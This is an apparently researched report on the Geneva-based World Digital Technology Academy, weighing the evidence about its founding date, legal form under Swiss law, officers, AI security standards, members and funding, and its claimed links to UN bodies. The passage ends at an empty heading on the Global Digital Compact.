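# The World Digital Technology Academy in Geneva: Founding, Leadership and Links to the United Nations

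## What the academy is and how it was set up in Geneva

The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) is a nongovernmental organisation that publishes security standards for artificial intelligence and runs certificate programmes for people who work with it. It says it was founded in April 2023. A year later it published two standards for testing the security of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. These drew attention largely because of who had worked on them. The World Digital Technology Academy's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) lists one person from OpenAI and one from Anthropic among the working group's co-chairs. Its authors and reviewers include employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Baidu, Tencent and Ant Group, as well as a researcher from NIST, the US government's standards institute. A third standard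 followed that September, and *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft* (Chen and Feng, 2024), a report in the South China Morning Post, opened with the pairing of Chinese and American companies.

A nongovernmental organisation (NGO) is a body that private people or institutions set up without a treaty and outside any government. Much of WDTA's public activity takes place around two bodies that governments set up. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which has 54 member states, is the principal UN organ for economic and social questions. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is a smaller group of states under ECOSOC that meets every year in Geneva. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, serves as the commission's secretariat. CSTD was discussing AI well before WDTA existed. It devoted its 2019–2020 work between sessions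 to AI, big data and robotics, according to the Geneva Internet Platform, an information service on digital policy.

### The founding date

The evidence for the April 2023 date is thin. Chen and Feng give the date, with Geneva as the place, in an article published seventeen months later, but they don't name a source for it. Their article is the best-known press source for the date, and their newspaper belonged at the time to Alibaba, whose affiliate Ant Group, a WDTA partner, had helped write the standard they were reporting on. This connection is no reason to think the date is wrong.

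A press release from Cyberport (2025), the technology park that the Hong Kong government owns, gives the same month. The date is in the "About" paragraph at the end, where partners in a joint event normally print whatever text each organisation supplies. WDTA almost certainly wrote this paragraph, because it switches from "WDTA" to "we" halfway through. It is therefore a more direct source than the newspaper, but it is still WDTA's statement about itself.

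WDTA's papers from the spring of 2024 give no founding date, either in the foreword to its first standard or in the concept note for the event where it presented the standards, the World Digital Technology Academy's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2024). UNCTAD carried that note on its website, which establishes that WDTA was active under its present English name by April 2024. For the year before that, the only source is WDTA's own account, which gives no day, founding meeting or list of signatories.

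"Established" could also mean that in April 2023 the founders adopted statutes, held a launch ceremony or obtained an entry in a register. Swiss law treats these as separate events, and they can happen months or years apart.

### How an association comes into being in Switzerland

NGOs in Geneva usually take the form of an association, which articles 60 to 79 of the Swiss Civil Code govern. To create one, the founders agree on a non-commercial purpose, such as a political, religious, scientific, cultural, charitable or social one, and write statutes that cover the association's purpose, resources and organisation. They need no notary, minimum capital or official permission. Under article 60, the association acquires legal personality as soon as the statutes make clear that its founders want it to exist as a corporate body. It can then own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own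 name. Before that, article 62 treats the founders as a simple partnership, in which the partners are personally liable for debts. Afterwards, only the association's own assets are liable, unless the statutes provide otherwise.

The code requires two organs:

- The general meeting of members is the supreme one. It elects the committee, admits and expels members, and decides whatever the statutes do not assign elsewhere. Members have equal votes, and a fifth of them can force a meeting.
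- The committee manages the association, represents it to outsiders and keeps its accounts.

Under article 69b, an association must have an external auditor only if it exceeds two of three thresholds in two consecutive years: 10 million francs in total assets, 20 million francs in turnover, and an average of 50 full-time staff.

Article 61 allows any association to enter the commercial register once it has adopted statutes and appointed a committee. An association must register if it runs a commercial operation in pursuit of its purpose, if it is large enough to need an auditor, or, since January 2023, if it mainly collects or distributes funds abroad for charitable, religious, cultural, educational or social ends. The last requirement has exemptions for associations at low risk of misuse for money laundering or terrorist financing. An association that has to register must also keep a list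 of its members and have a representative who lives in Switzerland.

All three rules were in force by April 2023. Whether any applies to WDTA depends on financial details that it has not given in its standards or press releases. For instance, if it sells certification regularly and in a businesslike way, it could count as a commercial operation.

### What "registered in Geneva" proves

The description of WDTA as an "international non‑governmental organization registered in Geneva" comes from *WDTA Releases International Standards for Generative AI and Large Language Model Safety*, by Ant Group's technology channel, AntTech. Ant Group is a member of WDTA and led the drafting of one of its standards. The text is available as a summary condensed and republished by a third-party site, BestHub, so the word "registered" may be the summariser's choice. The summary doesn't name a register or give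 a registration number or date.

If the phrase does refer to the commercial register, an entry there would show that a legal entity of that name exists with its seat in Geneva, that it has filed statutes, and that certain named people may sign for it. The registrar checks that the papers meet the legal requirements, but not whether the organisation carries out its stated purpose, where its money comes from or how many people work at the address. An association can also choose its seat in its statutes, so one with a Geneva seat may have most of its staff and management elsewhere. The register is a cantonal office unconnected to the UN, and its entries have no extra standing because of the UN's European headquarters in the same city.

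The phrase might also mean only that the statutes name Geneva as the seat. In that case there may be no public entry. A missing entry would not show that WDTA does not exist, since an association can have full legal personality without one. Zefix, the Swiss authorities' free online index of the commercial registers, lists each entity's legal form and seat. An entry for WDTA would settle most of what is uncertain here, and its date would help check the April 2023 date.

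Among other things, it would settle whether WDTA is an association. The main alternative under Swiss law is a foundation, a fund of assets that a founder dedicates to a particular purpose by notarised deed or by will. A foundation has no members and comes under a state supervisory authority if it serves the public. It acquires legal personality only when it enters the commercial register, whereas registration is optional for most associations.

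WDTA calls itself an "NGO" in the foreword to its first standard and an "international research organization (NGO)" in the text that Cyberport printed, but neither term denotes a legal form in Switzerland. It is more likely an association than a foundation, because an association consists of members and WDTA appears to have them. China Daily's *Linking the world* (2024) describes a ceremony in April 2024 at which Huawei, iFlytek, Ant Group and others received certificates as "member institutions". But a foundation can also run a membership scheme, and a certificate does not show whether its holder can vote in a general meeting. No published document confirms the legal form. WDTA's statutes would, and they would also show whether a company such as Huawei has the same vote as every other member, which is the default for associations under article 67.

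### The stated mission

In the foreword to its first standard, WDTA says it aims to become "a trailblazer in global digital tech innovation". It sums up its approach as a "3S principle" of speed, safety and sharing, and plans to speed up the creation of digital norms, lead research, encourage international cooperation and "maintain leadership in technological advancement". That same month, founding chairman Peter Major described WDTA more loosely as committed to a platform that inspires creativity, cultivates new ideas and fosters international cooperation, and that would drive sustainable growth and social progress, China Daily reported. He mentioned neither standards nor safety. This was probably stock WDTA wording, because CSTD chairman Muhammadou Kah described the vision in almost the same terms at an event in New York three weeks later, according to the WDTA release *Human-Centered Digital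 Technology Starts with Digital Talent Development* (PR Newswire, 2024).

Statements this broad are hard to test, and it helps to set each part of the mission beside what WDTA has produced.

The most tangible part of the academy's work is its standards. There were four by July 2025, according to TechNode Global's *WDTA Sets a New Global Benchmark for Single AI Agent Safety Testing* (2025), which reproduces a WDTA press release. The first covers applications that companies build on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It prescribes tests for each layer of an application, from the choice of the underlying model through the databases it draws on to its behaviour in daily use. A separate document covers the security of the underlying model itself. The second standard deals with how well a model withstands deliberate attack, and AntTech describes a scale of four levels, from random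 attempts (L1) to "white-box" attacks (L4), in which the attacker can see the model's inner workings. The third concerns supply chains, and the fourth is for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. WDTA and its partners call these "international standards", which is true in that people from several countries wrote them. But national standards bodies do not back them as they do standards from the International Organization for Standardization, and companies do not have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

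Training has grown into a large part of WDTA's work, though the foreword doesn't list it. At the New York event in May 2024, WDTA presented DigiBridge, a training programme for students, technology professionals and sector leaders. WDTA's executive chairman, Yale Li, also mentioned two certificates, one for AI security professionals and one for "Chief AI Officers". In February 2025, Li launched two more in Hong Kong for engineers and technical experts who work with large language models.

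WDTA calls itself a research organisation in the text that Cyberport printed, but the only output it lists there is its first three standards. Its international cooperation has consisted mostly of meetings, including one held alongside the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. *Digital Identity in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (World Digital Technology Academy, 2024), the organisers' summary of that meeting for the UN's website, recommends a global strategy for digital identity and a larger role for developing countries in designing it.

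AI governance, meaning the rules and oversight that shape how people build and use AI, is part of this mission in two ways, the first of which is technical. WDTA runs its standards and certification under a programme called AI Safety, Trust and Responsibility (AI STR), which it describes in the foreword as a core part of its international work. Governance in this sense happens inside a company. The first standard has a section on testing how an application is governed and another on transparency in decisions, and it recommends using outside auditors where a company cannot test a supplier's components itself.

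The second way is political. WDTA wrote in its April 2024 concept note that it wanted to "provide inputs to the UN and its Member States" as they designed AI governance and monitoring programmes. By then it had already issued a "WDTA Declaration on Global AI Governance", which is the first reference listed in the April 2024 standard, ahead of the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. At the launch of the fourth standard in July 2025, Li cited the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is far harder to govern once it has become part of society, and argued that testing and certification should be in place before then.

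So although the mission speaks of digital technology in general, all four standards and all four certificates concern AI.

### The change of Chinese name

At the September 2024 event, Xu Ting, a vice chairman of WDTA, also announced a change to the academy's official Chinese name. *UN Meet Focuses on Global Digital Identity Framework* (2024), an English-language report in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, describes the announcement but doesn't give the old or new name. WDTA's summary of the event for the UN's website doesn't mention the change.

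The newspaper paraphrased Xu as saying that the new name stressed the integration of "science and technology, engineering, and projects" and was meant to reflect a mission of academic research, talent cultivation and international cooperation. That list does not include standards, which had made WDTA known five months earlier.

The English name stayed the same, and WDTA was still using it in its July 2025 press release. The new Chinese name may not appear in Swiss records, because the commercial register accepts only Latin letters and an association's statutes need not include a Chinese name. If the statutes do include one, changing it requires a decision of the general meeting. Chinese-language sources from before and after September 2024 may use different names for the same organisation.

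## Founders, officers, internal bodies and members

In its publicity, WDTA calls Yale Li its "co-founder" and executive chairman, and Peter Major its "founding chairman" or, in some places, "honorary chairman". It names no other founder in its press releases from 2024 and 2025.

### Peter Major

Major belongs to Hungary's delegation at CSTD. UN CSTD's *List of participants* (2024), the official attendance record of the commission's April 2024 session, lists him as a special adviser at Hungary's permanent mission to the UN in Geneva, and UN CSTD's *List of participants* (2025) lists him as an adviser there. He also chairs the commission's working group on data governance, according to UN CSTD's *List of Participants* (2025), which covers the group's July 2025 meeting. The group includes governments, companies, academics and campaign groups. WDTA has its own entry in all three lists, and Major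 does not appear under it in any of them.

His WDTA title varies between "founding chairman" and "honorary chairman". The World Digital Technology Academy called him honorary chairman in its programme for 16 April 2024. Eight days later he was founding chairman in China Daily, and he had the same title in a May 2024 release and in the Cloud Security Alliance Greater China Region's *Proposal of the Data+AI Side Event for the 10th STI Forum* of May 2025. WDTA returned to "honorary chairman" in the July 2025 release that TechNode Global reproduced. Because WDTA had already used that title in April 2024, the change between the May 2024 and July 2025 releases does not mean that he stepped back in between.

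He most likely holds both titles. "Founding chairman" would mean he was the first chairman, and "honorary chairman" would describe his current position. If he ever ran the academy, he had stopped by April 2024, about a year after WDTA's stated founding date.

One report from September 2024 calls Major the chair of CSTD, which is almost certainly a mistake. Science and Technology Daily named Muhammadou Kah, the Gambian ambassador, as the commission's chairman that same month, as WDTA had in May. WDTA called Major a vice-chair both before and after that September. The mistake may have arisen because he chairs the working group. UN CSTD's participant lists give people's national posts and omit the commission's officers, but its session reports record the election of officers and would settle the question.

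### Yale Li

Li's Chinese name is Li Yuhang, and UN documents list him as Yuhang Li. The fullest account of his early career is *Dr. Yale Li*, a profile by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an international industry body for cloud security. He came to Microsoft from IBM in Canada, where he was chief technology architect. His jobs in 14 years at Microsoft included managing the Windows source code and working as a principal security architect on an emerging technologies team. In late 2014 he became chief cyber security expert at Huawei in China, a post at vice-president level.

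A later biography from BPB Online, a publisher of computing books, gives Li grander titles. It describes him as Microsoft's "Global Chief Security Architect", with over 15 years at the company, and as Huawei's "International Chief Security Officer". CSA's profile partly supports the Huawei title, as it lists "international CSO" among the areas he covered there. It doesn't support the Microsoft title, because a principal architect is a senior engineer and Microsoft has many of them. Li probably supplied the facts for both texts, but CSA's older, more modest profile is the safer guide to his time at Microsoft.

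Li has volunteered for CSA since 2010 and chairs its Greater China Region (CSA GCR). He also advises the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, according to China Daily. The conference is a Beijing organisation that Alibaba, Tencent, China's domain-name registry and others set up in 2022. Li's title of "Prof." in WDTA's press releases refers to part-time or practitioner posts at Chinese universities, including Xi'an Jiaotong and Zhejiang.

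### The other officers

Kah is vice chair of WDTA's Education Council, according to WDTA's release of May 2024 and CSA GCR's proposal a year later. The post suits his career, which was mostly academic before he became an ambassador. A biography from BPB Online, which credits a book to both him and Li, says he earned his doctorate at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, held senior posts at universities in Nigeria and Azerbaijan, and was vice chancellor of the University of The Gambia. It lists more than a dozen of his posts but not the one at WDTA, so the WDTA post is probably a minor commitment.

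Kah and Major are also both in the data governance group. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, where Kah is a visiting scholar, calls him the group's vice chair in an undated note, *Ambassador Kah Featured at the World Data Organization*. For the July 2025 meeting, UN CSTD lists him only as Gambia's ambassador.

Much less is public about Xu Ting, the vice chairman who announced the new Chinese name. A UN CSTD document from April 2024 lists him as WDTA's vice-chair, from Shanghai. It also lists another Ting Xu, a woman who was a secretary at the state-owned China Electronics Corporation in Shenzhen, and the two could easily be confused.

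The May 2024 release and the May 2025 proposal both list Melan Xu as executive director and "assistant to the chairman" (the chairman is presumably Yale Li). She is very probably the Mudi Xu whom UN CSTD lists for WDTA, as director in April 2024 and executive director in July 2025, just as Yuhang Li is Yale Li.

WDTA sent six people to the April 2024 session, and UN CSTD gives a city for each. It lists Li and a co-chair of the AI STR programme under Geneva, Mudi Xu and her assistant under Shenzhen, Xu Ting under Shanghai, and Ma Luo, an education director, under Seattle. Participants normally supply these details when they register, so "Geneva" may be WDTA's address rather than where Li works. The list is consistent with an organisation that has its seat in Geneva and at least some of its staff in southern China.

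The most recent dated evidence that Major, Li and Melan Xu held their posts is from July 2025. The most recent evidence for Kah's post at WDTA is from May 2025, and for Xu Ting's it is from September 2024. Nothing dated 2026 shows whether any of them is still in office. Kah's and Major's posts at CSTD are the most likely to have changed, because the commission elects its officers for limited terms.

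### Who decides

The Swiss Civil Code defines neither "honorary chairman" nor "executive chairman". If WDTA is an association, a title matters legally only if its holder sits on the committee or may sign for the association. Organisations generally appoint an honorary chair to recognise someone's standing or past service. An honorary chair opens meetings and lends their name to the organisation, but can vote only if the statutes allow it.

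An executive chairman leads the board and manages the organisation from day to day. With no separate chair to supervise the manager, that job falls to the other board members, and WDTA has not named them.

Li's public role fits his title. He launched the certificates, set out WDTA's programme in Hong Kong in February 2025, and was its only delegate at CSTD's session that April. Major has given opening speeches. Judging only by who appears in public, Li seems to run the academy. WDTA's press releases do not cover who elected him, for how long, or who could remove him. The statutes and the minutes of a general meeting would answer those questions.

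### Councils, committees and branches

WDTA's publicity mentions several internal bodies, most of them only in passing. The Education Council is known almost entirely through Kah's title as its vice chair. The chair's name is not public, and neither the May 2024 release nor the May 2025 proposal describes what the council does. It may oversee the training programmes, but the release credits DigiBridge, the largest of them, to WDTA as a whole.

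Almost as little information is available about the AI committee. According to Cyberport, Li said in Hong Kong that it was addressing problems such as deepfakes and data misuse. In a list of speakers, the Cloud Security Alliance Greater China Region describes Du Lan, founding president of an AI industry association in Guangdong province, as an "expert" of the committee, which might mean a full member or an outside adviser.

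The AI STR working group is much better documented, since it wrote the standards. One of its co-chairs is Ken Huang, who runs the AI training and consulting firm DistributedApps.ai, according to *Ken Huang*, a speaker biography from the cybersecurity association ISC2. He is very probably the "Llanjin Huang" whom UN CSTD lists as a co-chair of the AI STR programme. For the fourth standard, in July 2025, WDTA referred to a "task force" with people from Asia, Europe and North America, but did not explain whether this was the working group under another name.

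WDTA has also announced two regional offices. The first was an Americas headquarters, announced at its September 2024 event, which Science and Technology Daily reported without giving an address, a director or a legal form. Five months later, WDTA unveiled a plaque at Cyberport in Hong Kong for a "WDTA Asia-Pacific Institute (preparatory)", which is to lead work on regional AI safety standards and train specialists. The word "preparatory" suggests that the institute was still being set up. An announcement or a plaque does not create a legal entity, but if WDTA has formed one in the United States or Hong Kong, a local register should show it.

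### The Cloud Security Alliance and the Innovation Centre

WDTA and CSA GCR share a chairman and have several other ties. Huang co-chairs working groups at both WDTA and CSA, and CSA GCR's May 2025 proposal lists him as deputy director of its research institute. The two organisations jointly held WDTA's events at the UN in April 2024, September 2024 and May 2025. CSA GCR published the proposal for the May 2025 event on its website. Its office director was in Shenzhen in April 2024, as were two of WDTA's six delegates.

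None of this makes WDTA and CSA GCR a single organisation, and UN CSTD lists them separately, both under "Academia". But because Li heads both, the second name adds little independent support when they issue a joint statement or organise an event together.

The September 2024 event is the clearest case. Besides WDTA, the World Digital Technology Academy listed six organisers in its summary:

- Hungary, in whose delegation Major sits
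- Gambia, whose ambassador is Kah
- CSTD, where WDTA and the press gave both men offices
- CSA GCR, which Li chairs
- a "United Nations Digital Security Alliance"
- the International Academicians Science and Technology Innovation Centre (IASTIC)

So people with WDTA titles also held posts in, or represented, four of the six organisers. This is common among small organisations, which find partners through people they know. But much of the list is connected to three men, so it is weaker evidence of broad outside support than its length suggests.

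WDTA overlaps less with IASTIC. C.C. Chan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, founded IASTIC, and no WDTA officer is known to hold a post there. The two organisations have mostly shared events. IASTIC opened its US branch at the September 2024 event where WDTA announced its Americas headquarters, and in February 2025 both signed a memorandum of understanding with Cyberport on testing AI systems and training specialists.

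Cyberport identified Chan only as the founder of IASTIC, but he may have a closer role in WDTA. In the statement Cyberport printed, he promised that WDTA would keep to its 3S principle and added, "We will lead the establishment of AI STR standards and certification systems". He may have used "we" to mean the partners together, or he may hold a post at WDTA that Cyberport did not mention.

### Members, authors and reviewers

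The only members whose admission is publicly recorded are those that received certificates in Geneva in April 2024. China Daily names four: Huawei, the telecoms company where Li used to work; iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition software; Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay; and Linkong Huimin, a Beijing media company. It says "other units" also received certificates.

The article reads like publicity that one of the new members supplied. Its pictures are credited as "provided to" the newspaper, and more than half of the text is about Song Xiaodong, Linkong Huimin's chairman, and his alliance of metaverse companies. UN CSTD does confirm that people from all four companies attended the session that week, listed under their own companies' names in the private-sector section. It doesn't mention WDTA membership, but it had no reason to.

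WDTA's standards and press releases contain no membership categories, fees or full list of members. It is therefore unclear whether individuals can join, whether a company can pay for a higher grade, or whether "member institution" is a separate grade.

Many more companies are connected to WDTA through its standards and can easily be mistaken for members. Feng reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* that researchers from Nvidia, Meta and elsewhere wrote one of the two April 2024 standards, on generative AI applications, and that other companies reviewed it. Ant employees wrote the other, on testing language models. Feng disclosed the newspaper's tie to Ant through Alibaba. The table lists these roles alongside the certificates.

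| Company | Membership certificate, April 2024 (China Daily) | Generative AI application standard (Feng) | Language model testing standard (Feng) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Yes | Reviewer | Author |
| Huawei, iFlytek, Linkong Huimin | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Nvidia, Meta | Not named | Author | Not named |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Not named | Reviewer | Not named |
| Baidu, Tencent | Not named | Reviewer | Not named |

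Ant is the only company both known to have received a certificate and named as an author or reviewer. All four known certificate recipients are Chinese, while five of the eight companies named as authors or reviewers are American. Some of the American companies could be among the "other units" China Daily mentioned, but no published evidence shows that they are.

Helping with a standard also involves less than joining WDTA. An engineer can draft or review a text out of interest, because a colleague asked, or because the employer wants to follow competitors' work. None of this requires the company to join WDTA, pay it, or adopt the finished standard. Feng's article blurs this distinction slightly. Citing a WDTA statement, Feng writes that "the companies" released the standards, but then describes work by their researchers and reviewers. It is accurate to say that Nvidia employees helped to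 write a WDTA standard, but there is no support for saying that Nvidia is a member of WDTA or backs its certification.

### Funding and accounts

WDTA's press releases and standards contain no budget, accounts or list of donors. Swiss law does not generally require an association to publish its accounts. It is unknown whether WDTA is large enough to need an outside auditor.

Judging by its activities, WDTA's likely sources of income include membership fees, charges for courses and examinations, event sponsorship, and payments from companies that want a product certified, though it has not confirmed any of these. It also receives help in kind from the people who write and review its standards, whose employers may be paying for their time. Cyberport's February 2025 release mentions HK$3 billion of government money for Cyberport's own AI computing subsidy scheme, but no payment connected with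 the WDTA agreement.

Certification income would matter most because it can create a conflict of interest. Cyberport's published programme for the Hong Kong forum included an award ceremony for AI STR certificates, and by July 2025 WDTA had pilot certifications under way in finance and healthcare. WDTA both writes the standards and runs the certification programme, whereas the International Organization for Standardization leaves certification to other bodies and so earns nothing from passing a product. At least one WDTA member, Ant, both drafted a standard and sells the kind of system it covers. A fee schedule and a list of assessors and certified products would show whether WDTA keeps these roles apart.

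## How the academy is connected to the United Nations

WDTA is an NGO that takes part in UN meetings, and two people with WDTA titles have held office at a UN commission. The press has sometimes described a closer tie. Chen and Feng wrote that WDTA was "established in Geneva in April 2023 under a United Nations framework". The subheading uses the same phrase for the supply chain standard they were reporting on. They don't explain what the framework was or who told them about it.

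"UN framework" has no fixed legal meaning. It could mean that a UN body created WDTA, that ECOSOC has granted it consultative status, that the UN has admitted it to a particular process, or only that it takes part in UN events. The phrase is wrong for the standard even in the loosest of these senses, because WDTA and the companies unveiled the standard in September 2024 at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a technology conference in Shanghai, not a UN event.

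A UN body is also very unlikely to have created WDTA. The UN sets up new bodies by resolution or treaty. WDTA cites no such resolution in its standards or press releases, and it calls itself an NGO. UN CSTD's attendance lists have separate headings for UN bodies and intergovernmental organisations, and WDTA is under neither.

### Consultative status

An NGO with consultative status can send representatives to meetings of ECOSOC and its subsidiary bodies, submit written statements and sometimes speak. The Nigerian NGO dRPC lists these rights on a page about its own status, *Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) Accredited*. Consultative status doesn't make an NGO part of the UN, and ECOSOC doesn't vouch for the NGO's work by granting it.

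Applications go first to the Committee on NGOs, a group of 19 member states that meets in New York. ECOSOC resolution 1996/31, which governs the system, requires applicants to have existed for at least two years. Applications are due once a year. The deadline for the committee's 2026 sessions was 1 June 2025, according to *Reminder* (2025), a notice from CoNGO, an association of NGOs with consultative status.

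The committee considers applicants one at a time. In an automatic transcript of its early 2026 session (United Nations, 2026), the chair reads out a name and asks for comments. If no state has any, the committee recommends special consultative status within seconds. If a state has a question, the committee holds the application until the NGO answers. China asked one applicant about administrative costs that made up 84% of its spending. Cameroon asked another who its main contributors were and how much they gave. The United Kingdom asked a third where it was based, because its website and application gave different locations. WDTA would have to be ready for similar questions about its own finances and offices.

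The committee then sends its recommendations to ECOSOC, which makes the decision. The process can take years. In March 2026, a Vienna network of NGOs and 125 other organisations complained to the UN that the committee kept deferring some applicants even after they had answered every question. The committee then had 381 deferred applications and 237 new ones to consider, according to the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs' *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026).

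Under the two-year rule, no NGO can be "established" with consultative status. If WDTA's founding date is right, it could not apply until April 2025, seven months after Chen and Feng's article. Consistent with this, the UN Committee on NGOs' *Information Note for Participants* (2025) lists 258 new and 356 deferred applications for the session of May and June 2025, none of them from WDTA.

WDTA almost certainly had no consultative status in mid-2025, but it may have gained it since. An application sent in April or May 2025 would have been considered in 2026. ECOSOC's NGO committee met twice that year, and at its second session, in May and June, it considered another 102 new applications, which the United Nations (2026) said would go to ECOSOC in July. If WDTA applied in time, its name will be on the committee's list for one of those sessions, and ECOSOC's register of NGOs would show whether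 it succeeded. WDTA does not claim the status in its press releases of May 2024 and July 2025, though NGOs that have it usually advertise it.

UN CSTD's attendance lists are weaker evidence. In both 2024 and 2025, UN CSTD listed WDTA under "Academia", along with universities, and not under the heading for NGOs in consultative status. But the headings are unreliable. UN CSTD listed the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats, under the consultative status heading in 2024 and under "Academia" a year later. Organisations can also attend without the status. The CyberPeace Institute attended in April 2025 as one of the "other invitees" while its application for the status was deferred.

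### The WSIS+20 list

WDTA is on a UN list of organisations eligible to participate in WSIS+20, a high-level General Assembly meeting held in December 2025 to review what had happened since the World Summit on the Information Society twenty years earlier. *Eligible Stakeholders Encouraged to Participate in the High-level meeting*, from the UN's economic and social affairs department (UN DESA), names 136 organisations in roughly alphabetical order, with WDTA at number 134.

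This listing is the closest thing to accreditation that WDTA is known to have had, but it falls well short of it. The list also includes Google, Meta, the Walt Disney Company and the Technical University of Munich. At least two groups appear twice under slightly different names, so DESA probably compiled the list from registrations without checking them closely. It shows that WDTA could attend the meeting, but not that it did. Chen and Feng can't have been referring to it, because their article appeared more than a year before the meeting.

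### Side events

The remaining possible connection is taking part in UN events, which WDTA has certainly done. But its first known UN event came a year after its stated founding date, so taking part in events doesn't describe how it was established.

Most of these were side events. The UN has no single procedure for them, but the process is usually similar. The secretariat of a session invites proposals, and a government, UN agency or outside organisation submits a title, a short concept note and a list of speakers. The secretariat checks that the subject fits the session and allots a room and a time outside the formal meetings. The organisers arrange everything else. Approval covers only the slot and the programme entry, not what people say at the event or any document the organisers release there, and the states attending the official session don't vote on either.

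WDTA's event at the Palais des Nations in Geneva on 16 April 2024 shows how small the UN's part can be. UNCTAD (2024) listed WDTA as co-organiser and WDTA's Melan Xu as the contact. The listing's description is nearly identical to WDTA's concept note. UNCTAD does not seem to have edited either text, since the listing allots one hour to an event with a 90-minute panel, and the concept note dates a Chinese policy initiative to October 2024, six months after the event. WDTA released its first two AI standards there, but that did not make them CSTD documents. UN CSTD lists no one from WDTA among the panellists for its official sessions of 2024 and 2025.

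The table lists WDTA's known UN events. The May 2025 entry is based on the organisers' proposal, *Data+AI for Sustainable Industries Growth* (Cloud Security Alliance Greater China Region, 2025).

| Date | Event and place | Organisers | The UN's part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | "Shaping the Future of AI", Palais des Nations, Geneva | WDTA, CSA GCR | Side event of CSTD's annual session | UNCTAD; World Digital Technology Academy |
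| 9–10 May 2024 (dates of the forum) | DigiBridge, at the Science, Technology and Innovation (STI) Forum, New York | WDTA | Side event of a UN forum; a senior UN official gave a keynote | PR Newswire |
| 21 September 2024 | "Digital Identity in the Era of Artificial Intelligence", online, with no venue given | WDTA and six others | Side event of the Action Days before the Summit of the Future | World Digital Technology Academy |
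| 8 May 2025 | "Data+AI for Sustainable Industries Growth", planned for UN headquarters, New York, and online | WDTA, CSA GCR, Columbia University's Data Science Institute | Planned side event of the STI Forum, which meets under ECOSOC | Cloud Security Alliance Greater China Region |
| 11 July 2025 | "Global Consultation on the Social Aspects of Digital Technologies and AI", UN offices, Geneva | WDTA, UNRISD | A UN research institute as joint host | TechNode Global |

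WDTA's release about the DigiBridge event opens with the presidents of the General Assembly and ECOSOC, but they spoke at the forum, not at WDTA's event. The one senior UN speaker at WDTA's event was Tshilidzi Marwala, a UN under-secretary-general and rector of the United Nations University, who talked about generative AI in education. According to the release, Kah, then chairman of CSTD, also outlined a vision for the commission and WDTA to "jointly foster" a platform for innovation. The commission is made up of member states and would need to take a decision before entering a joint project, but WDTA doesn't cite one.

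The May 2025 proposal shows that the event was planned but doesn't confirm that it took place. It names speakers from Columbia and Google DeepMind, but the agenda is marked "TBC", so the line-up may have changed.

The July 2025 consultation is potentially the most significant of the five. WDTA wrote in its press release that UNRISD, the UN Research Institute for Social Development, was a joint host. UNRISD is an autonomous institute within the UN system, so if this is correct, a UN body put its name to a meeting with WDTA rather than only providing a room. An account from UNRISD could confirm this. WDTA unveiled its fourth AI standard at the meeting, but did not state in the release that UNRISD had helped to write the standard, reviewed it or endorsed it.

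The consultation is also the most recent UN event that a dated source shows WDTA helping to organise. CSTD met again from 20 to 24 April 2026, according to the events calendar of eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade. The attendance list for that session should show whether WDTA was there. The commission published its last two lists five to six months after the sessions.

### The digital identity event of September 2024

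The largest claims about the academy's UN links concern the event of 21 September 2024. It was part of the Action Days, two days of meetings for outside groups before the heads of state and government met for the Summit of the Future on 22 September, but Science and Technology Daily called the event part of the summit and reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had addressed it.

The UN's website carries a one-page summary of the event. Its headings still contain form instructions, such as "5–8 bullet points", so the organisers evidently filled in a template from the UN. One of their recommendations is to set international standards for AI systems "through programs like" WDTA's AI STR certification. WDTA was one of the organisers and was recommending its own product, but readers could easily mistake this for UN advice because it appears on a UN site.

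The summary doesn't mention Guterres, which proves little because it doesn't name any speakers. The newspaper's report gives better grounds for doubt. Its picture of Guterres is a screenshot. Major, Li, C.C. Chan and the UN's resident coordinator in China, Siddharth Chatterjee, all talk about digital identity, the subject of the event. The paraphrase of Guterres is about "UN 2.0", his plan for modernising the organisation, and the general need for digital solutions. Philemon Yang, then president of the General Assembly, talks about cooperation in a technological revolution. He and Guterres could have been speaking to a different audience. This is not conclusive, since Kah and the AI critic Gary Marcus also spoke about AI in general.

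The event's timing also suggests an online meeting with a largely Chinese audience rather than a live appearance by the Secretary-General. It ran from 9 pm to 10.30 pm on a Saturday, the night before the summit opened. If that was New York time, it was Sunday morning in China.

The organisers most likely played a video of Guterres. A message he recorded for them would be a modest but real sign of UN support, while footage of a speech he gave elsewhere would not be a sign of support. The organisers put a recording of the event on YouTube, and the UN publishes the Secretary-General's statements with the date and occasion, so comparing the two should show what was played. Without that check, the newspaper's claim is unconfirmed.

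The list of organisers also makes the event look more official than it probably was. It includes CSTD, but perhaps only because the commission's chairman, Kah, supported the event.

### The United Nations Digital Security Alliance

Another organiser was the "United Nations Digital Security Alliance" (UNDSA). Despite the name, it is most likely a private network around Li and Major.

UNDSA is older than WDTA. The contents of the *Global Digital Security Report 2022* (2022), which is on the website of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, list a preface signed by Li for "UNDSA" and Melan Xu for CSA. Major wrote a foreword, with "UN" as his affiliation. In a later submission to the UN, the Cloud Security Alliance Greater China Region called Major the honorary president of UNDSA. The known references to UNDSA therefore come from texts that Li or his organisations helped produce. No known UN page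 describes its mandate, members or staff.

Having "United Nations" in its name does not make the alliance a UN body. The Committee on NGOs, for example, treats the United Nations Association of China as an ordinary NGO. The alliance was not among the applicants for consultative status in mid-2025.

If it is a private network, the September 2024 event had five co-organisers, not four, with ties to WDTA's own officers.

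### The Global Digital Compact

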